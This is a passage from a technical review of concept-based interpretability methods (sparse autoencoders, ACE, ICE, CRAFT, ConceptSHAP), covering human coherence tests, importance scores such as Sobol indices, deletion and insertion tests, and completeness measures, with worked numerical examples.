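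Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on a smaller Gemma model. Four simpler methods, including a linear classifier and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. They also tested steering, which means making a model's answers include a chosen concept. To steer with the SAE, they increased the coefficient of the feature that best predicted the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model both worked better. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

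The results are less surprising given how SAEs work. The coefficients contain only information already in the activation, and the reconstruction loses some of it, so a classifier trained on the activation starts with an advantage. Language models are also trained extensively to follow instructions, which makes prompting a strong competitor to steering.

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept these findings but argue that the tests measure the wrong thing, because in each one someone has already chosen the concept. A linear classifier can find basketball players only after someone has thought of that concept and collected examples. They argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for.

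For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline. One can train an SAE on headlines, check which features predict clicks, and read their descriptions. The answer might be "surprise", which is a familiar idea, but the researcher would not have known beforehand that it was the one that mattered. Other researchers have used SAE-like methods to find out which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes the next line of a poem. (Several authors of *Position* also developed the method for headlines, so they are not neutral judges of it.)

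The distinction resembles the one between labelled testing and ACE. It explains the negative results well and suggests a way to combine the methods, using an SAE to find a concept and a linear classifier to detect it. Peng, Movva and colleagues also mention newer work in which SAEs do better with known concepts, particularly when cost matters.

Classifiers and prompts beat SAEs at detecting concepts, but they can't list unknown concepts. This doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovery, because k-means and NMF can list unknown concepts too. To justify the extra training, SAEs would need to find useful concepts that k-means and NMF miss on the same activations.

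## Do people recognise the discovered concepts as coherent?

Researchers have tested in several ways whether people think the examples of a discovered concept belong together.

In an intruder test, people see several examples of one concept and one example of something else, the intruder, and try to pick the odd one out. If they succeed, the group looks coherent to them. Among patches of grass, a wheel is easier to spot than a patch of moss, so scores can't be compared between studies that use different kinds of intruder. People can also find the intruder by its colour alone, without knowing what the other examples have in common.

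In a naming test, people describe the group in a word or two, and the researcher measures how well they agree. This shows whether the concept means the same thing to different people. The test underrates patterns that people can see but have no word for.

In a prediction test, people study explanations of a network's past decisions and then predict its decisions on new images. This test comes closest to how explanations are meant to be used. But if people do badly, the cause could be the concepts, the importance scores or the way the researchers displayed them.

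### The tests of ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people 15 intruder questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about hand-labelled concepts. Each question showed six images, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. People answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones.

The difference is 0.3 questions per person, and both scores are close to the maximum, so the test can't show which set is more coherent. ACE's concepts also had an advantage because the method removes outliers, whereas a hand-labelled concept such as "car" can include examples that look quite different from each other.

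In another experiment, 30 people saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class. They picked the real concept as the more meaningful group 95.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They then described the group in one word. On average, 56% of people used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the answers were one of the two most common words.

People therefore agreed much more about which segments belong together than about what to call them. Their agreement on names may be slightly inflated, because they were shown each segment with the photograph it came from and could have named something they saw there.

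### Matching regions to concepts

Zhang and colleagues tested the concepts that ICE finds with NMF, k-means and PCA. Each of 157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw images with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it matched. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one method and one of three networks:

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
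|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird photographs | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than k-means only on Inception-V3. With about 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The k-means scores don't apply directly to ACE, because Zhang and colleagues clustered activations at grid positions, while ACE clusters cut-out segments.

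The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, but someone guessing on all 15 questions would still pass about 60% of the time, so a few guessers may remain. The task also used only clear cases, with images that strongly activated the target concept.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect their understanding. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the PCA and NMF groups were equally confident (78%), but the PCA group was right 38% of the time and the NMF group 74%. The CRP study found a similar mismatch among people who used Integrated Gradients.

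Participants also described each concept in one or two words. The researchers turned the descriptions into word vectors and measured how similar the vectors were. The three methods differed significantly only on the bird photographs, where NMF and k-means both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59, so the naming test was less sensitive than the matching test.

In the matching test, which Zhang and colleagues call "task prediction", people predicted which concept ICE had highlighted, not what the network would output. The results are therefore better evidence about whether people find the concepts coherent than about whether they understand the network.

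### Intruders from the same class

To test CRAFT, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, four from one concept and one from a different concept of the same class. They compared ordinary concepts with the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in earlier layers:

| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 37 lay people | 61% | 67% |
| 36 machine learning experts | 70% | 75% |

All four scores are well above the 20% expected from guessing. The improvement for sub-concepts was statistically significant for lay people but not for experts. The scores are much lower than ACE's 99%, but this doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts are less coherent, since an intruder from the same class can look very similar to the other crops. A rectangular crop can also contain several things.

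Fel and colleagues also showed people a crop with two groups of crops it belonged to, a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group it fit better. Both lay people and experts chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. If CRAFT had split the concept arbitrarily, people would have chosen the sub-concept about half the time, so the split must follow something visible. But a narrower group of similar crops will usually look like a better fit, whether or not it corresponds to a useful idea.

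### Can people predict the network?

For the prediction test, Fel and colleagues used a benchmark with three tasks, each with its own classifier. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves and had a bias for people to discover. Another sorted leaves by features that untrained people find hard to see. The third confused red foxes with kit foxes in complicated ways.

People studied images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted the classifier's output for new images. The explanation method's score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the average accuracy of people who saw no explanations. For huskies and wolves, people were right 94.5% of the time with CRAFT and 61.6% without an explanation, so CRAFT scored 1.53.

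| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The last three are ordinary heatmap methods. CRAFT was clearly the most useful for huskies and wolves. On leaves, it led the best heatmaps by only 0.02. No method helped with the foxes, where people using CRAFT were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those without explanations.

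### Why recognising a concept may not help

An intruder test asks about one concept at a time. To predict a decision, people need to know which concepts are in the image, how much each one counts, and how they combine. Suppose a classifier chooses "wolf" when this score is positive and "husky" when it is negative:

score = 4 × snow + 0.2 × ears − 2

Both coefficients range from 0 to 1. Someone who learns the "ears" concept may recognise it perfectly, even though the concept can never change the decision by itself. Knowing about "snow" is enough to predict almost every decision, even if the snow examples include some white sky and people sometimes miss the intruder.

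The foxes may be harder because the two species have similar fur and ears. If the decision depends on slightly more of one concept or slightly less of another, a few example crops won't show people where the classifier's decision boundary is.

The results for ACE fit this account. People did almost perfectly in the intruder test with its concepts, but it scored below Grad-CAM on all three tasks in the prediction benchmark. PCA showed the opposite mismatch in ICE, where it preserved the network's predictions best but people recognised its concepts least well.

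### Neurons and discovered directions

There would be little reason to search for directions if individual neurons were as easy to understand as discovered concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual neurons are easier to interpret than other directions. They rotated the axes of the 256 channels in a late layer of AlexNet, an early image network, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old channels. A rotation loses no information, so if every direction were equally interpretable, the new units should match visual concepts as well as the old ones.

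Randomly rotated axes matched concepts less well than the original channels did, and the match got worse with larger rotations. This is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with individual channels. However, because the rotations were random, the experiment doesn't show how channels compare with directions from NMF or an SAE.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an automatic test that works for both neurons and directions. In earlier experiments, people chose which new image went with a neuron's examples. The paper compares several measures of image similarity as substitutes for human judgement, then uses one in place of the people.

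This makes it easy to test thousands of directions. But human accuracy was available only for individual neurons, so the substitute could be less reliable for directions. It may also give two images a high similarity score because of a feature that people wouldn't notice.

### Descriptions written and graded by models

When a language model has described an SAE feature, another model can grade the description by using it to work out when the feature is active. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* covers three common versions of this test:

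- Simulation: the grader predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word, and the score is the correlation with the real coefficients.
- Detection: the grader decides which texts activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the grader sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marks are on the words that activate the feature.

Simulation is a demanding test of descriptions. Bills and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8.

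Detection can be too easy if the other texts are random. Suppose a feature responds only to "Paris" but its description is "names of cities". The test has 50 texts that mention Paris and 50 random texts, two of which mention another city. A grader who follows the description makes two mistakes, so the description scores 98%. If all 50 other texts mentioned London or Tokyo, the same description would score 50%. This matters because, according to the survey, models often write descriptions that are too broad.

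A high score also depends on the grader's skill at spotting patterns. The survey recommends checking with people whether descriptions are accurate and clear, but finds that researchers who study how language models work internally do this less often than those in related fields. Some tests change a feature's coefficient and check whether the output changes as the description predicts, which measures something different from coherence.

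### SAEs trained on random networks

A description can be accurate even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of different sizes and on copies whose weights they had randomised. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent representation.

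Llama 3.1 wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE and graded them by fuzzing. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer networks had also found that description scores could be used to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

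Even in a random network, the word "cat" always enters as the same vector, so its activations are similar across sentences. An SAE can therefore find a "cat" feature in them, and "the word cat" correctly describes it, which helps explain the overlap. The score correctly reflects the feature's coherence, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the concept.

Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity is spread over different words. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract patterns. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

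High entropy alone isn't enough to show learning, because the noise control had it too. The control's features responded to many unrelated words, and their descriptions were useless. A feature that responds to many different words and still has an accurate description, such as "legal disputes", is better evidence.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and made part of the SAE random instead. One version fixed the decoder's concept vectors at random values. Another let them change during training, but kept each vector's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder's weights at random values.

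The table shows the results for one type of SAE on the small language model Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

(In the editing test, one might change the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language it gives for people there.) Description scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a nearly fixed decoder, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

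Korznikov and colleagues say that their random versions match trained SAEs on these tests. The best random version in each column does, but no single version matches the trained SAE in every column. They also ran 30 comparisons across different models, layers and SAE types. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on detection in 21 and on editing in 20. These measures often distinguish trained SAEs from partly random ones, though sometimes by a small margin.

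The nearly fixed decoder is also not entirely random, because training can still move its vectors towards useful directions. A vector of length 1 can satisfy the limit by being 0.8 times its random starting vector plus 0.6 times any perpendicular unit vector. It can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random vectors in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

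The version with the fixed encoder is the most relevant to coherence, because the encoder determines which texts activate a feature. Only about 30% of that version's features had a description score above 0.7, so description scores do fall when the pattern of activity is random. But 30% of a dictionary with 73,728 features is still more than 20,000, which makes a page of clear examples weak evidence that an SAE has worked.

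The researchers also compared trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP by looking at images. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used existing human labels on two collections of images. The labels in one collection describe the colours, shapes and patterns of birds, and those in the other, COCO, list the objects in everyday scenes. For each label, they looked for up to three SAE features that are active on the images with that label.

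Suppose images 1 to 4 show a bird with a striped belly and image 5 shows one without stripes. One feature is active on images 1 and 2, and another is active on images 3, 4 and 5. The researchers score a match by F1, which combines the share of images activating a feature that have the label with the share of labelled images that activate it. Alone, the features score 0.67 and 0.57. Together, they cover all four striped images and one unstriped image, and score 0.89. Allowing several features per label keeps the test from penalising an SAE for splitting a concept across features.

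A match could still arise because two things often occur together, such as a beak shape and a background. So Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs, changing only one property, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. They checked whether the features matched to "spotted" became active and those matched to "plain" became inactive. If the "spotted" features became active in 60% of image pairs and the "plain" features became inactive in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

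They compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. For the untrained SAE on CLIP, the results were:

| Measure | Change from trained to untrained SAE |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Little change |
| How well features predict human labels (FMS) | Little change on birds, a drop on COCO |
| Whether similar images stay close together (CKNNA) | Higher when untrained |
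| Match with human labels | Clear drop |
| Response to edited images | Drops to nearly zero |

CKNNA probably rises because a random encoder roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. The first two measures were designed to judge single features, but the researchers averaged them over a whole SAE, which makes this a somewhat unfair test of them. An SAE trained on a random network, as in Heap and colleagues' study, would be a harder control for all five measures.

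The two new measures sometimes give conflicting results. On birds, larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more chances to match a label by accident, and the edited images reveal these accidental matches. The researchers therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

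Both measures depend on the labels. A feature for a pattern that nobody annotated matches nothing and earns no credit, however coherent it is.

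## Does the network use the concepts it is said to have?

A concept can help rebuild a network's activations and still have little effect on its output. Photographs of St Bernards often show grass, so a search may well find a grass concept in the network's activations. As Fel and colleagues point out, the network might not need it to recognise the dog. Researchers therefore score how much each concept affects the output, and check the scores by removing or adding concepts.

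### Four importance scores

To compute each concept's score, the researcher changes an image's concept coefficients, rebuilds the activation from them, and runs the rest of the network to find the new class score.

- The directional derivative is the slope of the class score as one coefficient rises slightly. TCAV uses only its sign.
- Occlusion sets one coefficient to zero and measures how far the class score falls.
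- Integrated gradients raises all the coefficients together from zero to their actual values, averages the slope for one concept along the way, and multiplies it by that concept's coefficient.
- The total Sobol index multiplies every coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and repeats this many times. It measures how much of the variation in the output involves one concept's mask.

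These can disagree completely. Suppose the score for "police van" is the coefficient of "wheels" plus the coefficient of "police logo", but can't exceed 1. In one photograph both coefficients are 1.

| Method | Score for each concept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative | 0 | The class score is already at its maximum |
| Occlusion | 0 | The other concept is enough by itself |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second |
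| Total Sobol index | 0.6 | Shrinking both at random often lowers the class score |

All four values are correct. Neither concept is necessary here, but together they account for the whole score. Someone who relied on occlusion would conclude that the network used neither.

CRAFT uses Sobol indices because slopes in large networks are noisy. Fel and colleagues argue that the noise gets worse the further the chosen layer is from the output.

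### Sobol indices by hand

For concept *i*, the total Sobol index is

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only mask *i* varies) / (total variance of the output)

where the average is over the values of the other masks. Take an output of 3m₁ + m₂, with two independent masks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so the first term contributes 9/12 and the second 1/12. The indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The first concept has three times the effect but nine times the index, because variance depends on the square of the effect. For the same reason, 3m₁ − m₂ gives the same two indices, although the second concept now counts against the class.

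If the output is m₁ × m₂, each concept matters only when the other is present. The total variance is 7/144. With m₂ fixed, the variance is m₂²/12, which averages to 4/144, so the index is 4/7 for each concept. The two indices add up to 8/7 because both include the interaction, which accounts for 1/7 of the variance. Each concept accounts for another 3/7 by itself.

### Removing and adding concepts

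In a deletion test, the researcher sets the coefficient of the top-ranked concept to zero, records the class score, and continues down the ranking until no concepts are left. If the ranking is good, the class score falls early, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts from the top of the ranking, so a large area is better. (*FACE* tracks accuracy instead of the class score and reports the area above the deletion curve, so higher is better in both of its tests.)

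A third test, μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts. It measures the correlation between the total importance of each set and the resulting fall in the class score.

Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV by running insertion and deletion tests on 100,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet50V2, repeating the tests with five random seeds. Ordering concepts by Sobol index made the class score fall faster during deletion and rise faster during insertion than ordering them by TCAV score. The result held when they replaced NMF with PCA or either of two other factorization methods.

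The result is unlikely to be due to chance with so many images, but it covers only one network. The comparison also favours Sobol indices, partly because TCAV ignores the size of each slope. Sobol indices are also computed by shrinking the same coefficients that the deletion test sets to zero, so the test measures something close to what the index measures. Occlusion and integrated gradients would have been stronger baselines.

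### Why the last layer is a special case

Fel and colleagues later compared eight importance methods at four depths of a ResNet50. On average, the methods did better on all three tests towards the end of the network. The researchers also proved that four methods are optimal on these tests at the penultimate layer, the last before the class scores. The four are occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient × input (the slope times the coefficient), and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that leave the concept in place.

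The proof works because the class score at that layer is a weighted sum of the coefficients, as in ICE. Concept *i* contributes uᵢ(vᵢ · *w*), where uᵢ is its coefficient, vᵢ its vector and *w* the class's weights. Removing it lowers the score by that amount, regardless of which other concepts have been removed. Removing the three largest contributions therefore gives the lowest possible score after three removals, and any method that ranks concepts by their contributions is optimal. Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input all reduce to the contribution itself. RISE reduces to half the contribution plus a constant shared by all concepts, so it gives the same order.

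The slope alone is vᵢ · *w*, which leaves out how much of the concept the image contains. In the earlier example, fur had a slope of 2.5 for "dog" and grass a slope of 0.5. If an image has a fur coefficient of 0.1 and a grass coefficient of 1, fur contributes 0.25 and grass 0.5, but the slope still ranks fur first. SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at slightly altered coefficients, has the same problem. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those slopes, gives every concept a score of zero because the slope never changes.

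Sobol indices are not among the four optimal methods either. At this layer they are proportional to the squared contributions, so they give the optimal order when all contributions are positive but can fail when some are negative. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 1 and −2, and nothing else adds to the score:

| Ranking | Order of removal | Class score after each step |
|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 3, 1, −2 | 2, −1, −2, 0 |
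| By Sobol index | 3, −2, 1 | 2, −1, 1, 0 |

The second ranking does worse because removing evidence against the class raises the score. But the concept that contributes −2 affects the decision more than the one that contributes 1, so a researcher who wants to know which concepts matter in either direction might reasonably prefer the Sobol ranking.

### ACE's tests on photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the 100 classes they had studied, cut each image into segments, and assigned every segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. They then removed concepts from the images, or added them, in order of their TCAV scores.

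The top five concepts alone recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made Inception-V3 misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The researchers also plotted the results for concepts in random and reversed order, but this only partly separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of covering part of the image, because important concepts may also cover more of the picture. A better control would remove random segments with the same total area.

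In another experiment, they placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, and made 100 such images per class. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of the images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it was right over 40% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, since there are a thousand classes. (The paper prints 0.001%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the fraction.)

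The stitched images are strong evidence that the concepts can be sufficient for classification, at least for these classes. They also show that the network often doesn't need the parts to be arranged sensibly. Pieces of basketball jersey, for instance, seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball", though this doesn't show that the jerseys are necessary.

### Activations that the network never meets

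A class score may fall after a deletion because the network has lost a concept it relied on, or because the input or activation is now unlike anything from its training. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether because of this problem. They add that it isn't clear how to delete a concept. ACE paints its segments grey, HU-MCD masks them, and CRAFT sets a coefficient to zero. A deletion should remove the whole concept and leave the others untouched, but none of these methods guarantees this.

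Interventions inside a network also often produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three popular techniques, one of which replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. The autoencoder's reconstructions did so even when no concept had been removed.

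Whether it matters depends on what later layers do with the difference. If their weights ignore it, the output is unaffected. But Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which an intervention gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network has three hidden units and chooses class A when their total is above zero. The researcher adds the average difference between A and B activations to inputs of class B, expecting the network to switch to A:

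| Input | Hidden units | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, with the difference added | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, with the difference added | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered inputs switch to A, but the first kind gets its whole score from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input. Its switch is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises A, even though the experiment appears to have succeeded. Grant and colleagues also show that an altered activation can leave the output unchanged in one context and change it in another, so a test in a single context can miss the effect.

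This objection is much weaker at the penultimate layer. The class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, with no hidden units in between, so removing a concept changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution, even if the network has never produced the resulting activation. The objection applies fully to ACE, which changes pixels, and to concepts from earlier layers.

Strange inputs can easily cause errors, so they cast more doubt on ACE's deletion result than on its stitching result. They are very unlikely to make the network pick the right class out of a thousand over 80% of the time by accident.

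*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several other ways to address the problem that inputs with parts deleted are unfamiliar to the model. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs, but the retrained model may rely on different patterns from the original. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the gaps with estimated content. It was developed for a different problem, which is that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class.

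### Concepts that share the credit

Importance scores also depend on how the dictionary divides up concepts. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with high TCAV scores. If the network uses them interchangeably, removing one may change very little, as with the wheels and the police logo. The ocean would then look unimportant under occlusion but appear three times among the concepts with high TCAV scores.

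Splitting a concept can change the importance ranking even at the penultimate layer. Suppose "ocean" contributes 3 to a class score and "boat" contributes 2. Their Sobol indices are 9/13 and 4/13, or 0.69 and 0.31. If the dictionary instead contains two ocean concepts that contribute 1.5 each, the indices become 0.26 for each ocean concept and 0.47 for "boat". "Boat" is now the most important concept, although the network hasn't changed. Feature splitting could easily cause this in a large sparse autoencoder.

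Concepts that often occur together are hard to test separately. Computing Sobol indices involves masking each concept independently, so it includes cases where a van has no asphalt beneath it, even if every van in the photographs is on a road. This helps show whether the network relies on the van or the asphalt. But some of these combinations may never occur in practice, so the test may use activations unlike those that real images produce.

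The best remedy is to remove related concepts both separately and together. If removing any one ocean concept has no effect but removing all three changes the prediction, the network uses the ocean and the concepts are substitutes for each other. The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the size of the dictionary, so with a large dictionary one has to choose which groups to test, such as concepts with similar vectors.

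### An optimal ranking of poor concepts

The theorem about the penultimate layer holds for any dictionary, because its proof doesn't depend on what the vectors mean. Random vectors would also get an optimal ranking, with a μFidelity correlation of 1.

In the fur and grass example, one unit of NMF's grass vector adds 0.5 to the "dog" score, while one unit of the k-means centre for grass, which has some fur mixed in, adds 1.75. Both numbers are exact for their own vectors, but a researcher who labelled both vectors "grass" would get two very different accounts of how much the network relies on grass. The theorem also applies only to the rebuilt activation, so it doesn't cover whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

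The theorem is still useful because, at that layer, a single multiplication ranks concepts by their contributions in the same order as hundreds of random masks would. Any remaining disagreement must be about the dictionary or what "important" should mean.

One check on the dictionary is to compare it with one from an untrained network. Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50V2 with random weights and found that the top three concepts for "chain saw" were mostly based on colour, whereas the trained network's concepts included the engine and saw blade. This suggests that CRAFT's concepts depend on what the network has learned, but the comparison was visual and covered only one class.

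Kumar and Ahuja proposed a stricter test of the importance scores. They multiply each concept's coefficient by its importance, add the results, and compare the total with the network's output for every class. They first checked the test on an explanation copied from the network's own final weights, which should be perfect, and then replaced its importance scores with random numbers. ICE's measure of faithfulness remained perfect because it depends on the rebuilt activation and doesn't use the importance scores. On Kumar and Ahuja's measure, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, the error rose from 0 to 0.86.

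In a test of concepts from seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, the sparse autoencoder had the lowest error on a ResNet50, at 0.20. CRAFT's error was 0.88. Part of CRAFT's error probably arises because the test needs weights that add up to the class score, while CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. For the output 3m₁ + m₂, the correct weights are 3 and 1, but the Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reading Sobol indices as weights than against the concepts CRAFT found.

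### Recent interventions on discovered concepts

*FaCT* (2025) tests importance scores on a concept set shared by all classes. It uses B-cos networks, which let researchers calculate each concept's contribution to the output directly, even at early layers. Removing concepts in order of these contributions lowered the class score and accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices. Every ranking used the same concepts, so the difference must come from the scores. At early layers, a few concepts were active on every image, but the contributions still gave the best order when the researchers excluded those concepts from deletion.

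*FaCT* suggests that some older scores work well for a few concepts from one class but are hard to scale to a large shared dictionary. This is plausible for Sobol indices, since estimating thousands of them from random masks takes many runs of the network. However, the direct calculation in *FaCT* needs a B-cos network, so it can't explain an ordinary network that is already in use.

Grant and colleagues instead tried to make interventions more realistic. As their method learns which part of an activation to change, it penalizes changed activations that are far from natural ones representing the same thing. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the changed activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In a synthetic task, the distance between changed and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and interventions learned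 on one part of the data worked better on another. The researchers caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden routes like the one through the third unit. They recommend reporting the distance and repeating each intervention in different contexts.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* tests a concept by changing the input instead of the model's activations. It regenerates the input without the concept, runs the unmodified model on the new version, and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of random items. The paper criticizes earlier methods for intervening inside the model being explained, because the explanation and its test then shared the same parameters. Regenerating the input avoids this but makes the test depend on the generator. For example, if the generator also changes the lighting when it removes grass from a scene, the researcher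 may attribute the effect of the lighting to the grass.

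## How much of the network's behaviour do the concepts account for?

Every importance score can be correct even if the dictionary leaves out most of what the network uses. To check for this, researchers keep only the information in the discovered concepts and measure how well the network still works.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined completeness as

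completeness = (recovered accuracy − chance accuracy) / (network's accuracy − chance accuracy)

Recovered accuracy is the best accuracy one can reach from the concepts alone. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the recovered accuracy is 74%. The completeness is then (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8.

To find the recovered accuracy, the researchers compute the dot product of the activation at each position with each concept vector and set low values to zero. A small extra network, *g*, converts these concept scores back into a full activation, which the original network's remaining layers use to make a prediction. The researchers give *g* 500 hidden units and train it to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

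The score applies to a whole set of concepts because some concepts are informative only in combination. Suppose there are ten concepts, each present half the time independently of the others, and a network answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows whether each of nine concepts is present can still only guess the network's answer, so completeness is 0 for those nine and 1 for all ten.

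Completeness measures accuracy against the correct labels, not agreement with the network's predictions. If the network and its concept-based version are both right on 90% of images but make mistakes on different ones, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 20% of the images.

### Learning a complete set and dividing the credit

Yeh and colleagues' method learns the concept vectors and *g* together, so that the concept scores predict the right label. Two further terms in the objective keep the concepts coherent by pulling each vector towards the patches that match it best and pushing different vectors apart.

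ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the concepts using Shapley values. Suppose "head" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "fur" alone has 0.4, and both together have 0.8. "Head" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.5. "Fur" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.8, the completeness of both concepts together.

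The researchers first tested the method on synthetic images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Graduate students looked at the patches closest to each concept vector and chose the shape the patches had in common. The students found all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. The older methods sometimes returned the same shape twice or a shape that didn't affect the labels. The new method's advantage is unsurprising because only it trained its concept vectors to predict the labels, although ACE did use TCAV scores to choose among its clusters.

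On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method found 53 distinct concepts for an Inception-V3 network and had the highest completeness of the methods compared. One concept, grass, was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The researchers checked each concept by adding matching phrases to the end of every test review. The average score, where higher means more positive, fell from 0.52 to 0.10 and 0.36 for the two negative concepts and rose to 0.59 and 0.68 for the two positive ones. The concept with the largest effect did not have the highest ConceptSHAP score. The researchers suggest that another concept was better at detecting mildly negative reviews and so contributed more to accuracy.

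### Could random directions score as well?

Because *g* is flexible, it can extract information from concepts that mean nothing. In the fur and grass example, every activation is an amount u₁ of fur, (2, 0, 1), plus an amount u₂ of grass, (0, 3, 1). Take two arbitrary directions, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Their dot products with the activation are

s₁ = 2u₁ + 3u₂

s₂ = u₁ + 4u₂

From these, *g* can compute u₁ = (4s₁ − 3s₂)/5 and u₂ = (2s₂ − s₁)/5 and rebuild the activation exactly. The two directions have a completeness of 1, although neither represents fur or grass.

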